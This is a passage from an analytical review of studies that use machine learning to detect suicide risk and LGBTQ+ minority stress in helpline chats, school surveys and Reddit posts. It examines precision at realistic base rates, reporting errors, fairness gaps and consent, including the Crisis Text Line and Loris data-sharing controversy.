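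Isolation and low self-esteem are also common results of minority stress, so the classifier might raise more false alarms for LGBTQ+ users who are unhappy but not suicidal. The researchers did not test this. They report no results by sexual orientation or gender identity, nor whether words such as "gay" or "trans" affected the predictions. They do warn that their sample was not gender-balanced and may reflect mainly how girls and women express suicidal thoughts.

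### Why the scores would not carry over to the live service

The team chose its non-suicidal sessions in a way that made them easy to recognise. It drew 500 at random from those that counsellors had not marked as suicidal, then replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. It also dropped sessions that were very short or broke off early. A live service gets all of these sessions, including chats with teenagers who injure themselves without wanting to die, and such sessions are among the hardest to classify.

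The team held back 337 sessions for testing, then duplicated some from the rarer classes to reach 420, with a third in each class. The precision of 0.69 for advanced engagement therefore applies only to this artificial mix. Suppose that 1,000 live sessions comprise 900 non-suicidal ones, 70 with milder ideation and 30 with advanced engagement. With the same error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 22 of the 30 advanced sessions but wrongly flag about 22 of the 70 milder ones as advanced, for a precision of about 50%. If it also flagged 2% of the non-suicidal sessions as advanced, the 18 extra false alarms would lower precision to 35%.

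The predicted probabilities would be wrong too. If the sessions within each class stay the same and only the mix changes, the odds have to be rescaled:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from one-third to 3%, a predicted probability of 50% becomes about 6%, because its odds of 1 are multiplied by (0.03/0.97) / (0.333/0.667), or about 0.06. Calibration was imperfect even on the balanced test set, where the model underestimated the probability of suicidal thoughts or behaviour when its predictions were high and overestimated it when they were low. Thomas and colleagues say the model needs recalibrating before any clinical use.

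The reported scores have two further problems. The team used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, so the test sessions influenced the model, which tends to inflate results. Some of the printed figures are also impossible. The 95% confidence interval for the milder class's AUC of 0.85 is printed as 0.97 to 0.86, which is in reverse order and excludes the estimate. In the calibration analysis, the resolution component for the same class is given as 0.863, although it cannot exceed the uncertainty in the outcome, 0.222. A misplaced decimal point may explain the second error, since 0.0863 would roughly fit the overall result.

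### Net benefit

The study also estimated whether acting on the classifier's flags would do more good than harm, using the net benefit measure:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true flags, FP the number of false flags and n the number of sessions. The threshold probability, t, is the lowest risk at which the service would act. If a supervisor is willing to review up to five sessions to find one with advanced engagement, t is 0.2. The fraction t/(1 − t) is then 0.25, so four false flags offset the benefit of one true flag.

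The recall and precision for advanced engagement imply about 101 true flags and 45 false ones among the 420 test sessions. At t = 0.2, the net benefit is

101/420 − (45/420) × 0.25 = 0.21

This is equivalent to finding 21 true cases per 100 sessions with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, while flagging everybody has a net benefit of 140/420 − (280/420) × 0.25 = 0.17, because a third of the test sessions belong to the advanced class. The classifier's gain over flagging everybody is equivalent to finding about five more true cases per 100 sessions.

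A decision curve shows a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds t, where sessions with a predicted probability above t are flagged. For advanced engagement, the transformer's net benefit was 0.20 to 0.25 at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, better than flagging every session. For milder ideation, it was 0.10 to 0.18 at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5. For advanced engagement, the word-vector model did worse than flagging every session.

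These figures would not hold in the live service either, because net benefit cannot exceed the base rate. If 3% of sessions involved advanced engagement, even a perfect classifier could reach only 0.03. In the example with 1,000 live sessions and 18 extra false alarms, the krisenchat model would reach about 0.01 at t = 0.2. The model could still be worth using, because flagging everyone at this base rate would do far more harm than good.

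### What reviewers made of the Utah model's mistakes

An older study, *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), analysed 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis app for clients of any age in Utah, Idaho and Nevada. It used the mix of cases that counsellors had recorded, with 14.7% of conversations rated as moderate risk or above. The classifier learned to separate these from the rest.

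The team continued pre-training a language model on 120,000 SafeUT conversations before training it on the counsellors' ratings. Its AUC was 0.90, only slightly above the 0.88 of a logistic regression on weighted word counts. The language model had much higher sensitivity than the regression (62% against 40%) but much lower precision (60% against 76%). Much of the gap in missed cases may therefore reflect where each model's threshold fell.

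Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations on which the language model and the counsellor disagreed. Of the 32 higher-risk conversations that the model had missed, the reviewers judged 15 to be lower risk. Suicide came up in 24 of the 32, but in 20 the client's original problem had been resolved by the end. This suggests that the counsellors and the model were rating different things. Counsellors had to rate the whole conversation, while the model's estimate tended to fall as a client calmed down.

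Broadbent and colleagues take the review as evidence that the model learned real signs of risk despite errors in the counsellors' labels, but the results are mixed. The reviewers considered 17 of the 32 missed conversations higher risk, and six of the 32 involved referral to emergency services. The article's figures for the 33 false alarms are inconsistent. The table lists 13 that the reviewers judged to be higher risk, but the text implies about 20. If the table is right, the reviewers agreed with the counsellors on 37 of the 65 conversations.

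The reviewers also did not read a sample of the conversations on which the model and counsellor agreed, so it is unclear whether the labels were especially unreliable in the disputed cases or whether reviewers would overturn many ratings in any sample. Nor did they examine any conversations in which both the model and the counsellor missed a risk.

The results also call for caution because the model processed the counsellors' messages as well as the clients'. A worried counsellor asks more about safety and may call for help, so the transcript partly reveals the judgement that the model is supposed to predict. This is a bigger problem if the model is used to warn a counsellor who has not noticed a danger than if it is used to check records afterwards. The researchers had no demographic data on clients, so they could not test the model on LGBTQ+ youth.

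### Words about LGBTQ+ identity in Israeli crisis chats

Only one of these helpline studies examined LGBTQ+ identity, and it used the words in the chats to do so. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) analysed 17,564 Hebrew chats held between 2017 and 2021 on Sahar, an Israeli helpline. Volunteers had marked 17.5% of the chats as containing explicit suicidal thoughts. When three clinical psychologists independently checked 600 chats, agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

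The team compiled lists of phrases for 20 categories, including hopelessness, loneliness, previous attempts and LGBTQ-related stress. It counted the phrases in each chat and entered the counts into a logistic regression. The model's AUC was 0.85, but it found only 48% of the suicidal chats, with a precision of 73%. The method is easy to inspect, however, because each category has a single weight.

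For users aged 10 to 17, mentions of a previous attempt were the strongest sign of current suicidal thoughts, with an odds ratio of 2.71. For those aged 18 to 20, hopelessness and self-harm were the strongest signs. The researchers also report differences between men and women, such as loneliness being a predictor only for women. They did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, so the findings about sex are tentative.

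LGBTQ-related phrases were associated with a lower chance of suicidal thoughts. Among users aged 21 to 40, the odds ratio was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.93). One more unit of such wording would lower a chat's predicted probability from 30% to about 20%. A program that lowers its risk estimate because of these phrases could leave a suicidal gay or transgender person without help.

Grimland and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Everyone who contacts the helpline is distressed, and many contact it because of bullying or trouble over their identity without being suicidal. LGBTQ+ people can therefore be at higher risk in the population even though words about these problems indicate lower risk among the helpline's users. The model also adjusts for hopelessness and self-harm, which may be how the effects of stigma show up in a chat.

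The result may also be a coincidence. With 20 categories and four age groups, there were 80 associations to test, and about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The article mentions no correction for this, and it reports no significant association with LGBTQ-related words in either younger group. The phrases are also a poor measure of identity, because a girl who writes about her gay brother may match the list and a gay boy who writes only about school will not. Sahar recorded gender as male or female, so transgender and nonbinary users cannot be identified in the results.

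### Small numbers in Lebanon

The most recent study, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026), uses phone calls and does not focus on young people. The researchers worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline. Software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names and places, so the researchers received only text. Operators had completed the Columbia scale's five questions on suicidal thoughts during the calls. A call counted as high risk if the caller had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan.

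The team fine-tuned language models on the Arabic transcripts and on English translations of them. One English model correctly flagged 16 of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 42. The main Arabic model correctly flagged 12 and wrongly flagged 3. At t = 0.2, their net benefits were 0.24 and 0.19, but the comparison is uncertain because there were so few high-risk calls. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity were 67% to 97% for the English model and 44% to 84% for the Arabic model.

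The same models did much worse when the team prompted them without fine-tuning. The Arabic model found none of the 18 high-risk calls, and the English model found 11. A service that prompts a general-purpose model without testing it could therefore deploy a tool that misses every high-risk call.

Macro-F1, a popular summary score that averages the F1 scores for the two classes, can hide a model's failure to detect anyone at risk. One small model that labelled every call "no" still had a macro-F1 of 0.41. Others flagged almost everyone when the task was to find a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts, and they scored between 0.34 and 0.37. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity alongside macro-F1.

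The study's sample is also unusual. The researchers started with 987 transcripts but could use only 383, mostly because the rest had no matching assessment. They excluded calls longer than ten minutes, which may well include some of the most serious. They give no results by age, gender or sexual orientation.

| Service | Conversations | What counts as a positive | Share positive in test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision | Sexual orientation and gender identity |
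|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| krisenchat, Germany | 1,348 | Advanced engagement | 33%, after duplication | 0.87 | 72% | 69% | No results reported |
| SafeUT, US | 5,992 | Counsellor's rating of moderate risk or above | about 15% | 0.90 | 62% | 60% | No demographic data |
| Sahar, Israel | 17,564 | Explicit suicidal thoughts | about 18% | 0.85 | 48% | 73% | Male or female only; LGBTQ-related phrases counted |
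| Embrace, Lebanon (English model) | 297 | Method, intent or plan | 30% | 0.93 | 89% | 73% | No results reported |

The services define a positive case differently, so readers cannot use the table to rank the classifiers. None of the four teams measured errors separately for LGBTQ+ youth. To do that, an anonymous helpline would have to ask users about their sexual orientation and gender identity and store the answers with transcripts of very private conversations.

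### Did the young people agree to this?

krisenchat's terms of service state that it may use data for research without identifying anyone, and Thomas and colleagues treated this as informed consent. They removed identifying details, left out users who were under 14 or had not given their age, and had approval from an ethics committee. Still, a 15-year-old who opens a chat in distress is unlikely to read the terms, let alone picture three strangers rating the conversation.

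Van Wyk and Gibson were more candid in their New Zealand study, *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* (2022). They read 125 text conversations from Youthline, a service for people aged 12 to 24, and stated that they did not have the clients' permission. The clients were anonymous, and the researchers thought that texting them later to ask might distress them. They also argued that health services routinely review their own records to improve. If a teenager's parents check their phone, a later message about the helpline could also reveal a secret.

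boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, goes further and argues that refusing to learn from such conversations would itself be unethical. danah boyd, a technology researcher, was a founding board member of Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer people in crisis by text. The charity used old conversations to train new volunteers and to decide whom to answer first when there were too few of them. People who text today therefore benefit from what others wrote earlier. boyd does not pretend that those people consented, writing that "A ToS is not consent" (ToS meaning terms of service), and she acknowledges that the signals used to order the queue can be biased.

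### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Her account is part of a dispute over a very different use of the same conversations. Tim Reierson, a former Crisis Text Line volunteer who campaigns for changes at the charity, writes in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024) that its website promised researchers in 2016 and 2017 that it would never share data for commercial use. The promise had disappeared from the site by the end of July 2017. A for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed that November, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the charity's conversations with identifying details removed. Loris, which was run by the same person as the charity, used them to develop software that helps customer service staff deal with upset customers.

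The board had hoped Loris would bring in money, boyd writes. The charity kept a significant share in the company and had turned down other groups that wanted to buy the data outright. She voted for the plan because she thought teaching more people to handle difficult conversations might reduce the need for a crisis line, but she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022.

Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the charity ended it three days later. The charity defended itself by saying that the data were anonymous and that every texter received a link to the terms at the start, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020. Dena Trujillo, the charity's chief executive, adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that the relationship had been public and that the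 charity made no money from it. She took charge after the data sharing stopped, but she had earlier worked for an investor in Loris.

Reliable anonymity addresses the fear that someone will be identified, but not the complaints that the charity broke a promise or that people seeking help had not expected their data to improve a company's customer service. The privacy group EPIC had supported the charity's efforts to share data safely with academics, but it objected that commercial use crosses an ethical line however well the data are anonymized (EPIC, 2022).

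Transcripts can still suggest a texter's sexual orientation after names are removed. In a 2015 talk, Nancy Lublin, co-founder of Crisis Text Line, said that a texter who used the words "sex", "oral" and "Mormon" was questioning whether they were gay. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, quotes the remark as an example of how the charity used its data internally. Such an inference may be wrong, but if it is right and the texter has told nobody, they would be outed if someone worked out who they were.

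Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement, asked Loris to delete the data and updated its terms. In October 2022 it published separate terms for volunteers, whose words also appear in the transcripts. Since 2023 an ethics board has reviewed its in-house research, as one already did for research by outsiders. Since the charity's early years, texters have been able to have their conversations erased by sending the word DELETE.

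The basis for consent has changed much less. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, starting a conversation still counts as agreeing to the policy. The right to erase a conversation helps only people who know about it, and erasing a transcript does not change a model already trained on it.

Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the charity's guidelines on sharing data with academics, mainly distinguishes between research and commercial use. He notes that ethics boards often waive consent for data without identifying details, and that people trust companies with their data less than they trust researchers. Under his distinction, a study like krisenchat's would be allowed, but a licence like Loris's would not. The distinction is less helpful when a company sells a risk classifier back to helplines, because that use is both commercial and intended for people in crisis.

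A helpline could instead ask for permission in one plain sentence at the end of a chat, and give the same help whatever the person answers. People who broke off early would never see the question, and people who are guarded about their identity might be more likely to refuse, so a classifier trained on the remaining chats could be least accurate for both groups. Permission is a harder problem with the youngest users because, as Reierson points out, research on children must follow stricter rules, which often require a parent's permission. If a teenager texted a crisis line because they could not talk to their parents about being gay, asking the parents for permission could cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent.

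## Predicting suicidal thoughts from questionnaires and short written answers

Questionnaires avoid some of these consent problems because respondents know they are being asked about their mental health. Researchers have built many models that predict suicide risk from such answers. Most use no language processing, since their input is ticked boxes and ratings on a scale. The labels usually come from a questionnaire too, so people count as suicidal if they say they are.

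### Daily questions around the Lunar New Year

Lei, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment and Machine Learning for Predicting Suicidal Ideation*, studied 103 sexual and gender minority people aged 18 to 29 in China. They sent each person a short survey twice a day for 25 days, a method called ecological momentary assessment. The surveys ran from before the Lunar New Year until after it. Families gather for this holiday, and relatives often ask young adults about marriage and children, which can be painful for someone who has not come out.

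Each survey had six mood scales, such as relaxed to tense and tired to awake. It also asked whether the person had experienced stress because of their sexual orientation or gender identity since the last survey, how much it worried them, and what it was about, with choices including marriage, fertility, money, family discrimination, work, study and socialising. Participants received 100 yuan if they completed at least 60% of the surveys, and overall they completed 94.5%.

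The team summarised each person's answers in 60 numbers, such as their average tension, how sharply it changed, and how often money had caused them stress. A program called LightGBM then built a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by simple splits (say, whether they reported money stress more than five times) and corrects errors left by the trees before it.

The outcome was a single item from the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, which participants answered one, three and eight months later. Anyone who reported thoughts of being better off dead, or of hurting themselves, on at least several days counted as having suicidal ideation. This broad definition can include people who want to injure themselves but not to die.

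| Follow-up | People with suicidal ideation | AUC | Importance of money stress (0–100) | Importance of socialising stress | Importance of marriage stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 (25%) | 0.80 | 83 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 months | 30 (29%) | 0.76 | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| 8 months | 32 (31%) | 0.74 | 97 | 81 | 67 |

Ten to twelve days of answers were enough for an AUC above 0.70. Answers given during the holiday produced better forecasts than those given before or after it. Family stress was an important predictor during the holiday, while stress about work and study was important only before and after it.

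Daily feelings became less useful for predicting suicidal thoughts over time, while stressful events remained useful. Swings between relaxed and tense, or between awake and tired, were important predictors at one month but less so later. Lei and colleagues suggest that people judge their whole situation more harshly while they are tense or tired, then gain some distance from the mood. A simpler explanation is that bad moods pass, whereas sources of stress such as parental pressure to marry can last for months. The study did not test either explanation.

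The importance scores count how often the trees used a feature to split people. They don't show whether the feature raised or lowered the risk estimate, or how much accuracy depended on it. The scores for events rose over the same months that the AUC fell, so events made up a larger part of a model that was predicting less well.

### What 103 people can show

The team tested the model with cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every group had served as the test. They repeated this procedure three times. This keeps a person's own answers out of the model that scores them. But all the data came from the same 103 volunteers and the same holiday, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would work elsewhere.

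The published 95% confidence interval for the AUC at one month, 0.78 to 0.81, is far too narrow for 25 cases. It probably describes how much the result varied between test runs on the same people. A standard formula for sampling uncertainty gives roughly 0.69 to 0.91. At eight months the equivalent range is about 0.63 to 0.85, so the decline in accuracy could be due to chance.

The reported precision is doubtful too. At one month, the model had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 78%. A quarter of participants reported suicidal thoughts, so about 54% of the model's flags should have been correct, but the article gives 74%. That figure would fit a group in which about 45% had suicidal thoughts, so the team may have balanced the classes before calculating precision.

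The one-month forecast got worse when the model also used each person's history at the start of the study, including current suicidal ideation, self-injury and past attempts. This is another warning sign, because such history is usually a strong predictor. With 60 features and only 25 cases, the model could easily overfit, and adding features increases that risk. The feature ranking is therefore tentative.

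The study shows that LGBTQ+ young adults will answer frequent questions about stress over their identity, and that their answers may help predict suicidal thoughts months later. Only five participants had ever attempted suicide, and Lei and colleagues had too few attempts to build a model for that outcome, so the study cannot show whether the method predicts attempts. It included no one under 18, and only ten participants identified as transgender men or women, too few to establish whether the model works for this group.

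### School surveys with many thousands of students

School surveys can provide much larger samples. Haghish, Czajkowski and von Soest (2023), in *Predicting suicide attempts among Norwegian adolescents without using suicide-related items*, analysed answers from 173,664 students aged 13 to 18. They trained another tree-based program to predict whether a student had reported trying to take their own life in the past 12 months. The program used answers to 168 questions about matters such as mood, friends, parents, bullying and drugs, none of which asked about suicide or self-harm.

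The model had an AUC of 0.92, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 90%. Haghish and colleagues rebalanced the classes for training but kept the original proportions for testing, where 4.7% of students had attempted suicide. Among 10,000 such students, the model would correctly flag about 359 of the 466 who had attempted suicide and wrongly flag about 953 others, so 27% of its flags would be correct.

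Two newer studies appear to do much better only because of how they calculated or reported precision. *Behavioral and social predictors of suicidal ideation and attempts* (Shahsavar and Choudhury, 2025) uses the CDC's 2021 survey of American high school students and reports a precision of 0.95 for attempts. About 10% of the students had attempted suicide, and at that rate the published figures are consistent only if "positive" means a student who had *not* made an attempt. On that reading, the model identified 68% of the students who had attempted suicide, and about a third of the students it flagged had done so.

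*Identifying minimal risk factors for adolescent suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (Park and Lee, 2026) reports a precision of 91% and an AUC of 0.97 for attempts among Korean students. Park and Lee tested the model on data that included artificial cases, created with SMOTE by blending the answers of real students. As a result, half of the test cases were positive, compared with 2.4% of the real students.

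| Survey | Students | Attempted suicide in past year | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published precision | Precision at the survey's own attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2014–2019 | 173,664 | 4.7% | 77% | 90% | – | 27% |
| US, 2021 | 17,232 | 10% | 68% | 81% | 95% | about 32% |
| Korea, 2022–2023 | 90,813 | 2.4% | 93% | 90% | 91% | 19% |

Even the 19% may be too high. Blending a boy's answers with a girl's can produce an invented student whose sex is coded as 0.4, a value no real student has. A model can then score well by identifying the invented students rather than the suicidal ones. Khosravi, Ahmed and Choudhury (2024), in *Predicting Suicidal Ideation, Planning, and Attempts among the Adolescent Population*, adapted SMOTE to round such values to 0 or 1, a step that Park and Lee do not describe. So and Yeo (2026), in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts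 among adolescents*, used 448,798 responses from eight years of the same Korean survey and call their models' performance only moderate.

Rebalancing the data is legitimate in training, where it is meant to help a model find more of the people with suicidal thoughts. Before rebalancing, Khosravi and colleagues' model classified 84% of the American students in their study correctly but found only half of those with suicidal thoughts. After rebalancing and tuning, it found 82% of them, with an accuracy of 80%.

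### Sexual orientation in the school surveys

None of the three studies in the table reports how often its model was wrong for LGBTQ+ students. The Norwegian data record gender as boy or girl, and the article mentions no question about sexual orientation or gender identity. Haghish and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model was fair to minority groups. Park and Lee included sex among their 14 candidate predictors, but not sexual orientation or gender identity.

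The American survey's standard questionnaire asks students whether they are heterosexual, gay or lesbian, bisexual or not sure, although some states leave the question out (Ferstad, Aslam and colleagues, 2024, *State-level population estimates of sexual minority adolescents in the United States*). Shahsavar and Choudhury do not give results for these groups, but they report that 36% of students who had had sexual contact with both males and females had attempted suicide, compared with 7% of the rest. Neither sexual identity nor the sex of students' partners is among their ten most important predictors.

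A model can reflect sexual orientation indirectly even when orientation is left out, because other answers differ with it. Serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions was one of the main predictors of suicidal thoughts in Shahsavar and Choudhury's model. In the CDC's *Adolescent Behaviors and Experiences Survey* of 2021, 72% of lesbian, gay and bisexual students reported this difficulty, compared with 38% of heterosexual students. Among those who attended school in person, 22% of lesbian, gay and bisexual students had been bullied there, compared with 10% of heterosexual students. A model that raises its estimate for these answers will flag lesbian, gay and bisexual students more often. Some of those extra flags will reflect real risk, but showing how many would require separate error rates for each group.

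Ferstad and colleagues used students' other answers to estimate how many were lesbian, gay or bisexual in states that had not asked about sexual orientation. In states that had asked, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average, even without the question about sexual partners. They published only state totals, which do not show that anyone could reliably identify a particular student. But the method first makes a prediction for each respondent, so a school that held named answers could try to predict which of its students are lesbian, gay or bisexual.

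### Predicting the past, and predicting suicidality from itself

All these school surveys ask about suicide attempts in the past year on the same form as the other questions. A model trained on them therefore estimates who has already attempted suicide, even if the article has "predicting" in its title. Some of the other answers may be consequences of the attempt. Contact with a psychologist or psychiatrist was the second most important predictor in the Norwegian model, and a suicide attempt is a reason to see one. A student heading towards a first attempt would not yet have had contact for that reason.

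Haghish and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use the word "predictor" without implying cause. They also cite research in which risk scores from models of past attempts predicted later ones, including first attempts. That makes the approach more promising, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot confirm that their model would do the same.

The proper test of prediction is to follow people over time, but such studies often have few cases to analyse. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) used data from 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in China to predict suicide attempts within 30 days after treatment. Only 30 patients made an attempt, nine of them in the test set. The best single model had an AUC of 0.83 on that set. In cross-validation, a combination of two models classed a tenth of patients as high-risk, and 20% of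 that group attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest. At those rates, about three in five attempts would occur outside the high-risk group.

Using questions about suicide to predict suicidality is another pitfall. Shahsavar and Choudhury list two models that used suicidal ideation and suicide plans to predict attempts, one for Chinese medical students with an AUC of 0.925 and one for Korean adolescents with an AUC of at least 0.94. Such answers are reasonable warning signs, but a student who reports a plan has already given an adult enough reason to act. A model that includes these answers should have to outperform the simple rule of talking to every student who reports a plan.

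The Norwegian team avoided this problem, though its model still predicts past rather than future outcomes. The daily-question study avoided both problems, because participants answered the mood and stress questions before the outcome was measured, and none of those questions mentioned suicide. However, 19 of the participants already had suicidal thoughts at the start, so some of the model's success may come from recognising people whose thoughts persisted, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

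### What free text adds

Structured questions predicted suicidal thoughts better than written answers did in an early comparison, although written answers could reveal things that the questions don't cover. In *Novel Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) to Predict Suicidal Ideation*, Cook, Progovac and colleagues (2016) followed 1,453 adults in Madrid who had been discharged from hospital after a suicide attempt. Through a phone app, participants answered structured questions about sleep, appetite, anger, medication and wellbeing, and one open question about how they were feeling that day. The outcome was whether they reported lacking the will to live at any point during the study, and 58% did.

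| Input | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured answers, age and sex | 76% | 62% | 73% |
| Free text, single words | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Free text, word sequences | 57% | 62% | 64% |

Flagging people at random would have given a precision of 58%, so the text model was only slightly better than chance. The words it linked most closely to suicidal thoughts included the Spanish for "race", "restrooms" and "congested", alongside more plausible ones such as "alone" and "will die". Many of these links probably arose by chance because the collection of texts was small. A current language model would make better use of the same replies, so the study is only weak evidence against using free text. Its participants were also about 40 on average, and the article does not report their sexual orientation or gender identity.

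Spoken answers gave better results in *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* (Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues, 2020). Ten therapists in American schools recorded 267 sessions with 60 students, whose average age was about 13, and asked them about hopes, secrets, anger, fears and emotional pain. Classifiers trained on mostly hospital interviews from two earlier studies were then tested on transcripts of the sessions. This external validation gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

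Those figures are less reliable than they look. Many sessions come from the same students, and one therapist's nine students account for 36 of the 70 sessions that counted as positive. A model could score well by learning how a few students talk. Several of the researchers, including Cohen, worked for Clarigent Health, the company developing the technology. The researchers left differences by sexuality to future research.

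The labels limit how well the study can measure the value of language. A session counted as positive if the student had ticked either of two questionnaire items, one about self-harm or being better off dead and the other about serious thoughts of ending their life. The classifier was therefore predicting answers that the therapist already had. If a student denied suicidal thoughts on the form but revealed them in conversation, a correct flag would count as an error.

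To find out what text adds, researchers would have to compare a model that uses only ticked answers with one that also uses written answers, and check the results against something other than the same questionnaire. Neither Cook's team nor Cohen's reports such a comparison, although combining ticked and written answers helped The Trevor Project's triage model.

### Who will see the answers

People know what a questionnaire is asking, so they can refuse, skip a question or lie. This makes questionnaires fairer than analysing messages people wrote for someone else, but it also lets people hide their distress from a reader they fear. Questionnaires can reach students whom nobody is helping. More than half of the Norwegian students who reported a suicide attempt had not seen a psychologist in the past year.

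Haghish and colleagues cite research in which respondents reported up to three times as much suicidal behaviour in anonymous surveys as in surveys that identified them. A school has to know who gave the answers to help a student, so it cannot offer the anonymity that encourages honesty. If half of the students the Norwegian model would have caught gave guarded answers and were missed, its sensitivity would fall from 77% to about 39%.

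Removing the suicide questions helps only a little, because the remaining ones are sensitive too. A gay teenager may not want a teacher to see that he is unhappy with his parents or that classmates threaten him, because the teacher would probably ask why. Conditions were much easier in the daily-question study, whose participants were adults who had told the researchers about their identity to join. If a school copied the question about stress over being LGBTQ+, many students could not answer it honestly without coming out to whoever read the form.

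Some students will leave such questions blank, and the usual ways of handling missing answers can hide them. Shahsavar and Choudhury replaced each missing answer with the most common one, so a student who skipped the question about forced sex would count as having said no. Park and Lee excluded 18,983 students, 17% of the total, over unanswered questions. Ferstad and colleagues also filled gaps with the most common answer, but added a marker to show that the student had not responded. Including this marker in a suicide risk model could show whether skipping a particular question is a sign of risk, but students would then lose some of the protection that skipping gives them.

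## Reddit posts and the detection of minority stress

Since 2019, researchers have used posts from LGBTQ+ forums on Reddit (called subreddits, such as r/lgbt) to train classifiers that detect minority stress. A student who leaves a question about sexuality blank on a school form may write about it at length on an anonymous forum. People write these posts for one another and choose which troubles to mention and how to describe them. They don't label their posts for minority stress, so the labels have to be added later. In these datasets, another model labeled most of the posts.

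### What the annotators counted as stress

Saha, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The Language of LGBTQ+ Minority Stress Experiences on Social Media*, collected 12,645 posts from r/lgbt made between January 2016 and May 2018. Their codebook, or set of labelling rules, defined three kinds of stress based on Meyer's theory. Prejudice events include violence, insults and legal discrimination. Perceived stigma covers the fear of rejection and the strain of hiding one's identity. Internalized LGBTphobia is hostility that people have absorbed from society and direct at themselves.

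Two of the researchers labelled 50 posts independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91). One of them then labelled 300 more and consulted the other about 16 difficult cases. When the second researcher checked a random sample of 50, the kappa was 0.79. Of the 350 posts, 145 expressed minority stress.

A post counted as showing minority stress only if the stress was the writer's own and still present. Posts about a friend's abuse, or about a painful experience the writer had put behind them, did not qualify. In their error analysis, Saha and colleagues found that the classifier wrongly flagged some posts of both kinds. It also missed some posts in which people phrased their stress as a question or misspelled words.

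*The LGBTQ+ Minority Stress on Social Media (MiSSoM) Dataset* (Cascalheira, Chapagain and colleagues, 2024) describes a second, much larger dataset of 27,709 posts and comments from seven other subreddits, including ones for lesbian, bisexual, transgender and questioning people. Saha was one of the researchers, and the new codebook built on the old one. Nine annotators, including clinicians, students and LGBTQ+ community members, labelled 5,789 posts between September 2021 and February 2023. They trained until their agreement reached a kappa of at least 0.80, or 90%, and met every week to settle disputes.

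| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prejudiced events | Discrimination or violence |
| Expected rejection | Fear of mistreatment, including any mention of "homophobic" people in the writer's life |
| Identity concealment | Hiding one's orientation or gender identity |
| Internalized stigma | Accepting anti-LGBTQ+ ideas as true |
| Gender dysphoria | Distress because one's gender does not match what society expects of one's birth sex |
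| Minority coping | Dealing with one of these stressors, for example by asking for advice |
| Minority stress (overall) | At least one of the first four |

The annotators took posts literally and left out whatever they could not attribute with confidence. They therefore excluded posts in other languages, heavily self-censored posts, and poems and song lyrics, which may not describe the writer's own life. They also excluded stigma over polyamorous or asexual relationships, and worries about a new law that had no clear effect on the writer. Downloading had separated the titles from the posts, so the annotators did not label stress that only the title made clear.

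The most serious exclusion is stress in which several stigmas combine. If a Black gay teenager described racism and homophobia as a single experience, the annotators could exclude that passage as outside the codebook. A classifier trained on the remaining labels would learn to label such passages as free of minority stress. The team also excluded hostility from other LGBTQ+ people, such as gay people's contempt for bisexual people. The 2019 codebook had counted this hostility as minority stress, so the same post can be positive in one dataset and negative in the other.

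People outside these teams have found the rules harder to apply. In *Minority Stress Experienced by LGBTQ Online Communities during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Yuan, Verma and colleagues (2022) applied the 2019 codebook to 2,800 tweets, most of them labelled by two students. Their kappa was 0.54 before discussion and 0.73 afterwards. Tweets are short and lack context, which may explain much of the added difficulty.

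Some of the posts may also not be by LGBTQ+ young people. Cascalheira and colleagues assumed that users were LGBTQ+ unless they called themselves allies. Yuan and colleagues selected Twitter accounts with LGBTQ+ terms or emojis in their profiles, then checked 40 by hand and could confirm only 32 owners as LGBTQ. The other eight had expressed support or mentioned work with an LGBTQ+ organisation. Neither Reddit dataset is limited to young people, so a classifier that works on them may do worse on posts by teenagers.

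### When one model marks another's work

Saha and colleagues trained a small neural network on their 350 labelled posts, using 659 features such as word categories, common phrases and terms from a list of hate speech. In cross-validation it had an AUC of 0.80 and classified about 75% of posts correctly, compared with 58% for always answering "no stress". The team then applied it to the whole collection, where it labelled 4,419 posts (35%) as stress.

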